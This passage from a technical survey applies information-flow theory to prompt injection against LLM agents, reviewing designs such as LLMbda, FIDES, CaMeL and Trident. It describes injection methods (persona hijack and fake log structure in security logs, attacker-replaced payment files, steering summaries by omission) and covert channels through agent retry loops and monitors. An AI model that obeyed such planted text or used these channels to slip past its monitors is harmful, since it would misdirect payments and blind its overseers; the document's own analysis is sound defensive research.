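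Security researchers met the same difficulty with secrets. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) studied communication paths that exist in a computer system contrary to its design. In one of their examples, a channel sends its first bit in one tick of a clock, its second in two, its third in four, and so on. The long-run rate falls to zero, so the Shannon capacity per tick is zero, yet the channel delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Min-capacity would correctly give 4 bits if those 15 ticks were treated as a single use. But their broader point is that capacity is an inadequate measure when a message is short but very sensitive, and min-capacity does not solve that problem.

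They proposed adding a "small message criterion", which specifies how long a message the system's owners will tolerate and how fast and accurately it can be sent. The owners can tighten these limits as the information becomes more sensitive. For the payment agent, even a single bit would be too much if it can release the money by itself.

### Gain functions

Quantitative information flow can count some outcomes as more valuable than others. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced g-leakage, which measures how much a channel's output helps an adversary. The adversary sees the output y and makes a guess w about a secret x. A gain function g(w, x) gives the value of that guess to the adversary. It can reward guesses that are close to the secret or partly right.

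Let π(x) be the probability of each secret. Before seeing any output, the adversary's best expected gain is

V_g(π) = max_w Σₓ π(x) g(w, x).

After seeing the output, the adversary can choose a different guess for each y, and the best expected gain becomes

V_g(π, C) = Σ_y max_w Σₓ π(x) p(y | x) g(w, x).

The g-leakage is log₂ [V_g(π, C) / V_g(π)]. If g is 1 for an exactly correct guess and 0 otherwise, this is the min-entropy leakage, whose maximum over all π is the min-capacity.

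*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), a later paper by the same group, uses a medical example to show what the weighting adds. A cancer test is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it, and one person in 125 has cancer. The best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so by the plain measure the test leaks nothing. If correctly identifying cancer is worth 124 times as much as correctly ruling it out, the best guess depends on the result, and the leakage is log₂ 1.83, or about 0.87 bits. This equals the test's min-capacity, which is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in its two columns, 0.90 and 0.93.

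No gain function can give a higher figure. The 2012 paper proved that g-leakage is at most the min-capacity, for every prior distribution π and every non-negative g, a result its authors named the Miracle Theorem. The key step is to replace each p(y | x) in the second formula with the maximum over x, which does not depend on the secret and so comes out of the inner sum:

V_g(π, C) ≤ Σ_y [maxₓ p(y | x)] · max_w Σₓ π(x) g(w, x) = M · V_g(π).

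If the gains are nonnegative, making p(y | x) larger never decreases the inner sum. With negative gains, this step fails, and the ratio may be meaningless because V_g(π) can be zero or negative.

The theorem covers every gain function because it concerns a ratio. Multiplying all gains by a million multiplies both V_g(π) and V_g(π, C) by a million and leaves the leakage unchanged. The ratio doesn't show the absolute size of the gain, which Alvim and colleagues illustrate with a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals one random user's password. The chance of guessing the entire database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. The chance of guessing the password of one user of the guesser's choice rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to certainty. Both chances increase by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the leakage is 10 bits in each case.

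For cases like this they also define additive leakage, the difference V_g(π, C) − V_g(π). It is close to zero for the whole database and about 0.999 for the single password. If the gains are in dollars, the difference is too, and can be compared with the cost of an attack. However, additive leakage has a maximum over all gain functions only if the gains are bounded. The difference can also mislead, because they consider a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, although both are rises of 0.3.

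### When the attacker chooses the input

These theorems are about secrets. In *Preface to the special issue on quantitative information flow*, Andrés, Palamidessi and Smith (2014) remarked that researchers had paid much less attention to measuring integrity than confidentiality. An attacker who writes the thread already knows x and has nothing to guess, so g-leakage must be adapted to apply to prompt injection. The results of Alvim and colleagues do not include this adaptation.

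One way to bound the attacker's expected gain is to treat the attacker's aim as the secret and the payment agent as the guesser. The attacker picks a text to suit an aim a, such as payment to a particular account. The agent reads the summary and takes an action w, which is worth g(w, a) to the attacker. The theorem then limits the attacker's expected gain to M times what the attacker would expect from the most favorable single action the agent could take without reading anything.

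An attacker may want $48,000 sent to an account the agent has never encountered. If all ten-digit account numbers are equally likely, the best fixed action brings the attacker $48,000 / 10¹⁰ on average. A 10-bit summary can raise this by a factor of 1,024, to about half a cent. Another attacker may want the invoice paid before the dispute is settled. The best fixed action is then to pay, which already brings the full value. The ratio of the attacker's gain with the summary to the gain from that fixed action is 1, so the leakage is 0 bits, even though the attack may be what causes the payment. The comparison here is with an agent that always does what the attacker wants, which is useless as a standard of safety.

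A more direct version drops the guessing. Let h(y) ≥ 0 be the harm that follows from summary y. Weighting the reference-distribution bound by harm gives, for every attacker text x,

expected harm ≤ M · Σ_y q(y) h(y).

In the one-bit payment case, M is 2 and q gives each answer a probability of ½. If paying costs $48,000 and holding costs nothing, the bound is 2 × ½ × $48,000 = $48,000, the whole invoice. Here too the harms must not be negative, because if holding the payment saved the company $10,000, the formula would give 2 × (½ × $48,000 − ½ × $10,000) = $38,000, less than the $48,000 loss an attacker can cause.

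A useful dollar limit on losses has to come from restricting the actions themselves. If the payment agent can send at most $500 without a person's approval, an attacker who fully controls one answer can cost the company at most $500. A hundred such answers could still cost $50,000, so the company would also need a limit on the total.

### Steering by omission

An attacker may only need the summary to leave something out. If a warehouse's complaint is the only reason to hold a payment, omitting the complaint is enough to get the payment released. There are only two outcomes, so the capacity of the attacker's influence over whether the complaint appears is at most 1 bit and can be less.

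The earlier model omits 10% of complaints without an attack and all of them under attack. For threads that contain a complaint, if no attacker text makes the model more reliable, the highest probability is 1 for omission and 0.9 for a mention, so M is 1.9 and the min-capacity is 0.93 bits. The capacity falls to 0.58 bits for a model that omits half of all complaints without an attack, and to 0.14 bits for one that omits 90%. In all three cases the attacker can make the omission certain. The capacity falls because the model already loses more of the information without an attack, so a low figure can mean that a summary was already of little use. Suppression, the measure of correct information lost, would show this.

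Choosing which facts to include gives an attacker many options when a thread is long. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of twenty facts for a summary, or nearly 14 bits of choice, even if every sentence in the summary is true. The attacker in the payment case needs just one selection that leaves out the dispute.

Such a summary is hard to spot because it looks like an ordinary summary of a thread in which nobody complained. PromptArmor is a defense that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions. Qu and colleagues concluded that it protects an agent's judgment only when the manipulation is an explicit instruction and the model removes it. If someone flooded a thread with accurate reminders of late payments, PromptArmor would have no instructions to remove.

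### Injected security logs

The best available figures on omission come from computer security. Security teams increasingly ask language models to summarize logs, the records of requests made to a network. Attackers write parts of these logs, because each entry can include the web address they requested, the browser name they gave and the username they tried. An attacker can therefore put text meant for the model in the same request that carries the attack.

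Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated 200 artificial log entries per condition, of which 120 recorded attacks such as database injection or password guessing, and planted text in one attacker-controlled field of each malicious entry. The model had to label each entry, summarize it or recommend a response. Combining these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four defenses gave 48 conditions.

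Two kinds of planted text had substantial effects. In "context manipulation", the attacker imitates the structure around the log so that the entry seems to end and be followed by a finished verdict. In "persona hijack", the attacker claims the authority of someone on the security team. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions and instructions disguised as encoded text mostly failed.

The naive defense just gave the model the entry. The structured defense put each field inside tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The sanitized defense did the same and also filtered out suspicious keywords. The constrained defense used the tags and the warning but not the keyword filter, and it forced the output into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or a pre-written sentence. The table gives the share of malicious entries for which the attack succeeded.

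| Defense | Context manipulation, summaries | Persona hijack, summaries | Persona hijack, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 96% | 49% | 68% |
| Structured | 75% | 44% | 15% |
| Sanitized | 27% | 35% | 22% |
| Constrained | 38% | 24% | 33% |

For labels, success meant that the model called a malicious entry benign. For summaries, it meant that the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or reached a harmless conclusion that the log contradicted. Pandey and Bhujang also counted explicit "benign" labels in the summaries. Under context manipulation they found none with any defense, even the naive one, where 96% of attacks succeeded. They explain that the model usually omitted the attack, softened its description or concluded that nobody needed to act, so a monitor looking only for explicit "benign" labels would miss nearly all of these summaries.

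Planted text could do this without producing a formal verdict, perhaps because a summary has to select and phrase evidence. But the count of zero explicit labels makes the split between omission and open falsehood look cleaner than it is. In the paper's example of a successful attack, the summary describes the traffic as routine and states that it has been classified as benign. The count apparently did not include such sentences, and the paper does not report separately how many summaries omitted the attack and how many misdescribed it.

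A model limited to three labels can convey at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per choice, but a persona hijack still got a third of malicious entries labelled benign. When summaries were limited to templates, the model under context manipulation chose one that leaned toward a harmless reading for 38% of malicious entries. With only two templates, each summary would carry at most 1 bit, but that bit would determine whether anyone investigated the attack.

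The 96% figure also means that the naive summaries lost almost all information about whether an entry was malicious. In the test, 60% of entries were malicious, so a reader would have 0.97 bits of uncertainty about each entry before reading a summary. Assuming that every successful attack led the model to report the entry as harmless, and that the model never raised a false alarm, the reader would still have 0.95 bits of uncertainty after reading a naive summary, compared with 0.59 bits with constrained output.

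These rates come from one old model and artificial logs, with a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points for the main figures. The study didn't test the model on malicious entries without planted text, so it doesn't directly show how often the model omits attacks by itself. The planted text disguised as encoded material is a rough substitute for that test. It succeeded in 0% of summaries under every defense, which suggests that the model rarely missed these attacks unprompted. The rates could be quite different for current models. A simulator that Pandey and Bhujang had based on earlier studies predicted that direct orders would work on 92% of labels with the naive defense, but they worked on none.

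Related evidence comes from criminal investigations, where language models now help examiners read seized files. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes small demonstrations on locally run models, in which notes planted in the evidence misled the model. The attacks exploit the fact that there is often too much material for an examiner to check everything the model reads. The paper recommends treating the model's output as a hypothesis to verify. An examiner can verify it against the files, but the payment agent never sees the thread. It would need another source, such as the warehouse's delivery records, to detect that the summary left out the dispute.

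## Rules for relabelling untrusted data as trusted

The payment agent can act on the summary only if a step called endorsement changes the summary's label from untrusted to trusted. Endorsement may be a single line in the program that connects the two models, and it changes only the label, not the wording. A formal policy therefore has to define when a program may endorse a summary and what an attacker may influence when it does.

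Kenneth Biba's integrity model, from the 1970s, gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Its strict policy forbids a program to read data below its own level or write data above it, so the payment agent could never read the summary. David Clark and David Wilson, who studied commercial bookkeeping in the 1980s, proposed a model that lets outside data in through certified procedures. Someone must certify in advance that such a procedure turns every possible input into valid data or rejects it. That is feasible for a routine that reads a date from a form. For a quarantined model, the certifier would have to vouch for the summary of every thread an attacker could write, which nobody knows how to do.

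### Robust declassification

Later researchers looked for conditions on relabelling, starting with declassification, which is the deliberate relabelling of secret data as public. Declassification is robust if an attacker has no influence over what the program releases.

A company's website might show suppliers whether an invoice is below its secret approval limit. If the limit is $50,000, a supplier who enters $48,000 learns that the limit is higher, and one who enters $60,000 learns that it is $60,000 or less. The program is not robust because suppliers choose what to learn and can find the exact limit with enough entries. It would be robust if the website published the limit first, because its answers would then reveal nothing new.

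Askarov and Myers (2011) made this precise in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* for programs that run indefinitely, such as servers, which earlier definitions had counted as secure by default. They represent the attacker's knowledge as the set of secrets consistent with everything the attacker has seen. A release is an output that shrinks this set. Attacker control is the set of attacks that lead to the same releases as the attack that took place, so a small set means a lot of control. On the website, the attacks equivalent to entering $48,000 are all the entries below $50,000. Higher entries lead to a different release, and robustness requires that no such attacks exist. The condition ignores attacks that stop the program before it releases anything.

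### Testing a value before endorsing it

Untrusted data can also decide whether a release happens. In an example from Askarov and Myers, a service must not release new data before a certain time, but it relies on the requester to say what time it is. A requester who lies gets the data early. A reasonable policy would let people ask for the data as it stood at any past time, provided that the service checks the claim first. For a report with a release date, the program could look like this:

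```
endorse(asked_for) if asked_for <= now then
    if asked_for >= release_date then
        return declassify(new_report)
    else return old_report
else return old_report
```

Suppose the release date is June 10. On June 1, a requester who claims a date of June 15 fails the first test, and one who claims May 20 passes it but gets the old report. On June 12, a requester who claims June 11 passes both tests. Requesters can still choose between the two versions after the release date, but they can't get the new one early by claiming a different date.

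Askarov and Myers call this construct a checked endorsement. They were the first to define it formally, though programmers already used it in web applications. The value counts as trusted only in the branch that follows a successful test. Their typing rule, which a compiler can check before the program runs, also forbids the test from using any untrusted data besides the value being tested. Otherwise, an attacker who sets both u and u′ could decide whether u passes a test that compares the two for equality.

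### Attacker impact

Integrity concerns how an attacker can change trusted data. Askarov and Myers define attacker impact as the set of attacks that would have changed trusted data in the same way as the actual attack. A small set means a powerful attacker. For example, if a program copies an untrusted number into a trusted variable and the attacker sends 5, the set contains only the attacks that send 5, whereas it contains every attack if the program ignores the number.

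Attacker impact is closely related to capacity. In a deterministic program that sets one trusted variable once, the impact sets divide all attacks into groups, one for each value the variable can take. The min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups, while attacker impact uses the groups without counting them.

The resulting condition is a form of robustness for integrity. Write t for the changes to trusted data so far and e for the next one. Let P(t, e) be the set of attacks that produce t and then e, and P⁺(t) the set of attacks that produce t and then any further change. Let Φ be the set of attacks whose runs match the actual run's endorsements up to some point and then endorse a different value. The condition is

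P⁺(t) \ Φ ⊆ P(t, e).

All attacks outside Φ that lead to another trusted change must lead to the same change. A program that copies u into a trusted variable without endorsing it fails this condition, because different values of u produce different changes. If the program endorses u before copying it, it passes, because an attack with a different u endorses a different value and so belongs to Φ.

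If a program endorses one untrusted value only when another untrusted value is nonzero, the attacker controls whether the endorsement happens, so the type system that enforces the condition rejects the program. In the supplier example, whether the program endorses a summary of the thread must not depend on the thread itself, except through a checked endorsement.

### Keeping secrets out of endorsed values

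Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, describe a password checker that takes a guess from an untrusted user, endorses it, compares it with the stored password and declassifies the yes-or-no result. Earlier type systems accepted a version in which the guess had a secret label. Faulty or malicious code could then supply the stored password itself as the guess, because the rules allowed one secret to be copied into another. The comparison would succeed, and the attacker would log in without knowing the password. The error is in the endorsement, which treats secret information as if the user had typed it.

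Their second example is a sealed-bid auction in which Bob cannot read Alice's bid but can submit "Alice's bid plus one". If the auctioneer endorses that bid, Bob always wins at the lowest possible price.

Cecchetti and colleagues propose transparent endorsement, a rule that lets a program endorse data only if the people who could have written it could also have read it. Prompt injection can easily break this rule. The quarantined model might read both the supplier's thread and a confidential note that exempts payments below $50,000 from a second signature. An attacker who has never seen the note can write that the amount due is the highest sum that needs only one signature, and the summary may then report an invoice for $49,999. The summary is labelled both secret and untrusted, so transparent endorsement forbids the program from endorsing it. The simplest remedy is to keep the note out of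 the quarantined model's input.

The formal definition compares four runs of the program, one for each combination of two possible secrets and two possible attacks. If switching attacks changes nothing in the trusted results under the first secret, it must also change nothing under the second. Otherwise, the secret has affected how much the attacker can influence. Robust declassification has the same form, with the roles of secrets and attacks swapped. If switching secrets changes nothing public under one attack, it must change nothing public under the other. Both definitions exclude some uninformative inputs, such as an attack in which the attacker gives the program two identical options and so learns nothing from its choice.

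Each guarantee alone holds only for programs that do not use the other kind of relabelling. A password checker, for instance, endorses a guess so that the guess can influence what the program later declassifies. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore combine the two guarantees into nonmalleable information flow, which compares runs only where their earlier relabelled values agree. They prove that every program their type checker accepts satisfies this condition. They also prove that data that is both secret and untrusted stays that way, whatever the program relabels.

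The definitions are still open to refinement. In *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic*, Soloviev, Balliu and Guanciale (2023) restate the definitions in a logic of knowledge and possibility, and find a potential problem in how one version of robust declassification treats programs that may never finish. In *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization*, Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues (2021) prove robust declassification for programs that can change whom they trust as they run.

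### Labelled conversations in LLMbda

Much of this theory assumes deterministic programs, but a language model's replies are random. Garby and colleagues account for this in LLMbda, their small language for writing agents. Every value in an LLMbda program has a label, which in the simplest version contains U if the value is untrusted and S if it is secret. Conversations and replies get their labels by the usual taint-tracking rule. If a reply is code, the program can run it, and the results inherit the reply's label.

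Two commands isolate conversations. The command fork runs part of the program in a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original, while the command clear empties the current conversation. A programmer can use them to build a quarantined model without a fixed two-model design. The program forks the payment agent's conversation, clears the copy, sends it the thread with a request for a summary, and keeps the reply. The summary has the label U, but the payment agent's conversation is unchanged and stays trusted unless the program sends the summary to it.

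The interpreter also tracks which data determined whether the current step runs. An untrusted value may not determine whether the program sends a message to a trusted conversation, because the absence of a message also carries information.

Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for programs that do not endorse anything. The guarantee makes an exception for runs that produce no result because they never finish or a policy check stops them. The table gives made-up probabilities for two threads.

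| Thread | "Pay" | "Hold" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| x′ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Two rows are compatible if the larger value for "pay" and the larger value for "hold" add up to at most 1. Here they add up to 0.9. If thread x led to "pay" with probability 0.9 and thread x′ led to "hold" with probability 0.9, the sum would be 1.8, and the thread would clearly be steering the decision. By the theorem, the rows are compatible for any two inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts. If the program always produces a result, compatible rows must be identical, so the theorem reduces to ordinary noninterference.

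The proof also constructs a single set of probabilities, adding up to at most 1, each at least as large as the corresponding entry in the row for every possible thread. The sum M over trusted results in the min-capacity formula is therefore at most 1. If no thread prevents a result with probability greater than d, then counting "no result" as another outcome gives M ≤ 1 + d. So the attacker's influence on the trusted outcome of one run is at most log₂(1 + d) bits, which is never more than 1 bit. An attacker can use this influence to stop a payment, but not to redirect it or change its amount. If code outside the interpreter keeps restarting failed runs, the influence could accumulate.

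### What remains after an endorsement

A payment agent that must learn something from the thread needs the endorse command. In Garby and colleagues' example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category so it can be used as the subject line of a reply. The command changes only the integrity part of a label, so a secret value stays secret. The result can't be more trusted than the data that led the program to run the command. If an attacker gets the program to generate code from the untrusted thread, any endorse command in that code has no effect.

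Programs that endorse data have a second guarantee, which Garby and colleagues call the insulated version of the theorem. Secrets do not reach public results, whatever the attacker writes or the program endorses. This version is the first theorem restricted to an observer who ignores integrity labels, so it does not guarantee integrity. Once the program has endorsed the supplier's summary, the guarantee still covers the company's secrets but not its payments.

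### Two restricted forms of endorsement

One endorsement can lead to others. If the program endorses the summary and sends it to the model that writes the agent's code, the conversation with that model remains trusted. The code the model writes then runs as trusted code, so any endorse commands in it take effect. An attacker could use one relabelled paragraph to get an account number relabelled later.

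In an appendix, Garby and colleagues describe a function called robust_endorse that blocks such chains. It uses a third mark, E, for data that has already passed through an endorsement. If a value already carries E, the function stops the run. Otherwise it relabels the value as trusted and adds E. The mark spreads to everything the program computes from the value, including through generated code, and no later step removes it. For this to work, the parser must reject any generated code that contains the plain endorse command, and policies that accept only trusted data need rewriting to accept data marked E.

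A second function, bounded_endorse, checks whether the value is on a fixed list. If so, it returns a trusted copy, and if not, it returns the original, still untrusted. It relabels the copy before comparing it with the list, because comparing the untrusted value would produce an untrusted result, and an endorsement that depended on that result would have no effect. With n values on the list, each use should let through at most log₂ n bits of the attacker's choice. FIDES relies on similar reasoning for yes-or-no answers.

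Garby and colleagues give no semantic characterization of either function. They have not proved the log₂ n limit for bounded_endorse, and they do not define in general terms what robust_endorse achieves. Two small programs show why robust_endorse is hard to define. One endorses an untrusted value u₁ and, if it is true, endorses a second value u₂. The other selects u₂ if u₁ is true, and then endorses whatever it selected. The attacker's u₁ determines whether a further endorsement takes place in the first program but not in the second. A definition based only on inputs and final results cannot distinguish the two, because both finish with the same value and the same label.

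A definition could instead treat each endorsement as an observable event, as Askarov and Myers do. Garby and colleagues believe that a definition based on what an observer learns at each event would fail for programs that use randomness. For example, an observer learns nothing when a program endorses a well-encrypted message, but can learn something from it if the key appears later.

### The banking test

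Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They combined each task with nine injection attacks and ran every combination three times with each of three models. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs.

The planner writes the agent's whole program from the user's request. It first practices on mock data, in which every file contains the same placeholder sentence, then writes a final program for the real data. This final program may include plain endorse commands, so the planner decides what to endorse before any untrusted text can reach the planner.

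Most of the attacks had little chance against this design, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or a file that the program for the user's task would never use. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including the two failures, which both came from a single combination. In that combination, the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. This attack succeeded in two of its three runs with GPT-5.2 and in none of its six runs with Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5.

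Two failures in 1,296 runs is therefore a poor guide to the risk in the supplier example, where the agent's whole job is to pay according to a document that an attacker may have written. CaMeL's developers found that the same kind of attack worked against their system and placed it outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues also consider information-flow defenses unable to stop it, unless the agent is never allowed to act on a file's contents. They report that removing the endorse command blocks the attack. In runs without attacks, removing the command reduced completed tasks from 36 to 30 out of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

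The agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policy checks on, but the agent's policies were looser. Its tool for sending money requires a trusted payee but accepts an untrusted amount, so it would not stop an attacker from inflating the sum on a genuine bill.

### What an endorsed summary can still contain

Suppose the quarantined model writes that the warehouse has withdrawn its complaint and that the $48,000 is due today. The first statement is false. The program endorses the summary and passes it to the payment agent.

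This program satisfies almost every condition above. The developer decided to endorse the summary before the thread arrived, so the attacker could not influence that decision. If the quarantined model read nothing secret from the attacker, the endorsement is transparent. The summary has not passed through an earlier endorsement, so robust_endorse accepts it. Only bounded_endorse would leave the summary untrusted, because it endorses nothing outside its list.

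When a program endorses a whole summary, the integrity condition of Askarov and Myers holds however much the attacker controls, because the condition excludes every attack that changes the endorsed value. Any attack that changes even one word of the summary is therefore excluded, and the remaining attacks all produce the same text. The condition holds equally for a one-bit answer and for a summary that could carry 2,490 bits.

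Garby and colleagues argue that the user's own request can justify endorsing an account number, because someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to trust that file. This explains why the program includes the endorsement. In the two failed runs, however, the user had presumably meant to trust the original file, not the attacker's replacement.

Checked endorsement can depend on content if the program has something trusted to compare it with. The service with the embargoed report can use its clock. The company could endorse an invoice amount that matches its purchase order, or an account number that matches its records. To test the claim about the complaint, the program would have to query the warehouse's own system, and would then no longer need the summary for that fact.

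The formal rule does not require a good test. Askarov and Myers allow a test that always succeeds, and use it to build a way of endorsing several values at once. The test could also be a language model that reads the summary and judges whether it looks honest, even though the attacker's wording could sway that model. A model that compared the summary with the thread might catch more errors, but the program would then break the rule unless it also endorsed the thread.

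## Replacing the summary with a fixed set of answers

A program can check the form of an answer even when it has nothing trusted to check the answer's truth against. If the payment agent needs to know only whether the thread contains an invoice and which supplier sent it, the quarantined model can choose from a fixed set of answers instead of writing a paragraph. The attacker can then influence which answers the model chooses but cannot add new ones.

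### Output schemas and constrained decoding

An output schema is a machine-readable description of the answers a program accepts. It might require a yes or no, one of three supplier names, or a record with several such fields. Ordinary software can reject any finished answer that does not fit the schema.

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. A language model produces one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. The decoding software finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid answer, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the schema allows only "pay" and "hold", each a single token, and an injected email makes the model assign 97% to "Sure", 2% to "pay" and 1% to "hold". After rescaling, the model answers "pay" two times in three. According to Costa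 and colleagues, the software that runs language models already uses this technique to keep tool requests in the right format.

The injection in this example still affected the answer because constrained decoding controls only the answer's form. The protection also depends on how narrow the schema is. If a record has a free-text field named "reason" alongside a yes-or-no field, the whole summary can go in the free-text field. The program must also choose the schema without using the untrusted text, because an attacker who could influence the schema could ask for a wider one.

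### Yes-or-no answers in FIDES

FIDES, the agent design that Costa and colleagues published at Microsoft in 2025, combines output schemas with integrity labels. When a tool returns a value with a more restrictive label than the planner's conversation has, FIDES stores the value in a variable. As in Willison's two-model pattern, the planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. The contents keep their own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow an untrusted body.

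Sometimes the planner needs information about a hidden value to choose its next step. A user might ask the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner sends the hidden emails to a quarantined model, with a question and an output schema that allows only true or false. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, which the planner opens with a separate command. If the answer is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants, and passes them to the calendar tool without reading them.

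Opening even a true-or-false answer makes the planner's conversation untrusted, and a strict policy would then block the calendar event. FIDES avoids this by adding a data type to each label. It orders the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string.

A bool is true or false, an enum is one item from a fixed list, and a string is free text. A policy can refuse a consequential action when the conversation is labeled (untrusted, string) and allow it when the label is (untrusted, bool), because untrusted data has then contributed at most one bit. Costa and colleagues argue that a single Boolean is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. That is reasonable for injected instructions, but one bit can still determine whether a payment is released.

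The type labels do not record how many answers a planner has opened. The join of bool with bool is bool, so a planner has the same label after opening 34 yes-or-no answers as after opening one, even though 34 bits are enough to encode any ten-digit account number.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks that FIDES and their basic agent each completed with no attack under way. Both had policy checks on.

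| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The average advantage of FIDES was 8 percentage points, and 16 with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes, but the researchers inspected them and found no real violations. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could then open untrusted variables and act on them.

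None of this tests the one-bit allowance. The evaluated planner did not use constrained decoding, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. Garby and colleagues also note that the evaluation kept the allowance switched off.

The test's labels were also lenient, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent changed it after seeing a large amount, without opening the transaction's subject line, and the policy allowed this because amounts counted as trusted. Someone able to cause a large transaction could therefore have triggered the password change.

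### Three models and a monitor

*Trident*, a paper from November 2026, describes an agent that keeps a running total of what the planner learns. In its example, the user's manager forwards a caterer's email containing an invoice and some requests. The user asks the agent to take care of them and pay from the team's account.

Trident divides this work among three models. The planner chooses the actions and receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, its earlier proposals and the replies to them, but never the email. The quarantined model reads the email and starts every query with an empty context. The third model writes the rules for the task before any model reads the email, using only the user's request, the tool descriptions and a root policy from an administrator. A reference monitor, which is ordinary software, checks every output from all three models.

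The rule-writing model works separately because text it reads can change the rules. Even the planner's requests for wider permissions could pass on the attacker's influence, since they depend on answers about the email. So if the planner proposes an action that the task's rules don't cover, the monitor asks the user, provided the root policy allows the action.

In the caterer example, the root policy permits payments of up to $5,000 to three vendors on file. The rules for the task include a template for one such payment, with the account number left blank. After the agent looks up the caterer, the monitor fills in the account number from the company's vendor records. An attacker can't redirect the payment by putting a new account number in the email, because the template accepts only an account from those records. Garby and colleagues point out that endorsing values from a small fixed list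 does not suit account numbers and amounts, which their banking agent needed to take from files. Trident handles the account number by making it a choice among known vendors.

### The price of an answer

Every answer from the quarantined model consists of control fields and payload fields. A control field has a finite set of allowed values, and the planner may see its value once the monitor has counted it against the limit on untrusted influence. A payload field can hold free text or anything else without a fixed range. The monitor hides the contents of a payload field from the planner and provides a handle, a name the planner can use to refer to them.

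The administrator sets the influence budget β before the task starts. For each control field, the monitor deducts log₂ of the number of values the field's schema allows. *Trident* gives the following amounts.

| Query | What the planner receives | Charge to β, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| CHECK | yes or no | 1 |
| CLASSIFY into k categories | one category | log₂ k |
| SELECT from n candidates | one candidate or "none" | log₂ (n + 1) |
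| COUNT up to N | a whole number from 0 to N | log₂ (N + 1) |
| EXTRACT | handles for the extracted values | 0 |
| COMPOSE | a handle for the written text | 0 |
| FORM | control fields and handles | sum over the control fields |

A FORM puts several questions in one query. For the caterer's email, the planner's form covers whether there is an invoice (1 bit) and which of the three vendors sent it (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits), for a total of about 2.58 bits. It also has fields for the amount and a draft reply, which stay sealed and add no bits to the total.

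This form has no option for an email that came from none of the three vendors, so a stranger's email must still be attributed to one of them. Adding a fourth option would raise the total to 3 bits, which seems worthwhile for a form that handles payments.

Trident counts zero bits of influence for a summary written with COMPOSE only because the planner never reads it. If the planner could read a 150-token summary, the same rule would count about 2,490 bits. The sealed summary can still become the body of an email to a colleague, who may believe a false claim in it, and Trident does not count that influence.

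The charge depends on the schema, not on the answer. Less obvious choices can also reveal something about the untrusted data to the planner, such as the length of a list that a tool returns, the order of its items, or the absence of an optional field. The monitor must hide each of these or charge for it.

### Why failures and denials cost bits

An attacker can influence the planner even if no answer reaches it. Injected text might make the quarantined model return something invalid, so the query fails. It might also put a forbidden account number behind a handle, so the monitor denies the payment. In both cases the planner receives FAIL instead of OK and may change its plan.

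Trident counts these replies against a second budget, the feedback budget σ. Every reply that could depend on hidden data uses one bit, whether the reply is OK or FAIL. The monitor reserves the bit before it reads any hidden data. If the remaining budget is too low, the monitor returns a fixed notice and does not carry out the action. Replies that depend only on information the planner already has, such as the OK for first fetching the email, use no bits.

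Counting only failures against the budget would not work. If the monitor did this with a budget of one bit and the planner made 100 calls, the planner could receive either no failures or one failure at any of 100 positions. That makes 101 possible histories, although one bit should allow only two.

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that plans by writing a program, has an unmeasured channel of this kind. Garby and colleagues explain that CaMeL tracks information inside its interpreter, but an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter reruns the agent after an error. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and the next attempt starts without any label recording that dependence. Most information-flow systems tolerate one leaked bit per run, but this loop can leak another bit with each attempt by testing a different part of the secret. Fourteen attempts could reveal a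 four-digit code, because 14 bits can distinguish 16,384 values and there are only 10,000 possible codes. CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce the leak, but that gives no formal guarantee.

The leak Garby and colleagues describe concerns secrets, but the same loop could also carry an attacker's choices to the planner. The attacker's text would determine which attempts fail, and the planner would receive those results before writing its next program. Thirty-four attempts would allow more than 10¹⁰ patterns of success and failure. The attacker would also need a planner that responds usefully to those patterns, which Garby and colleagues did not test.

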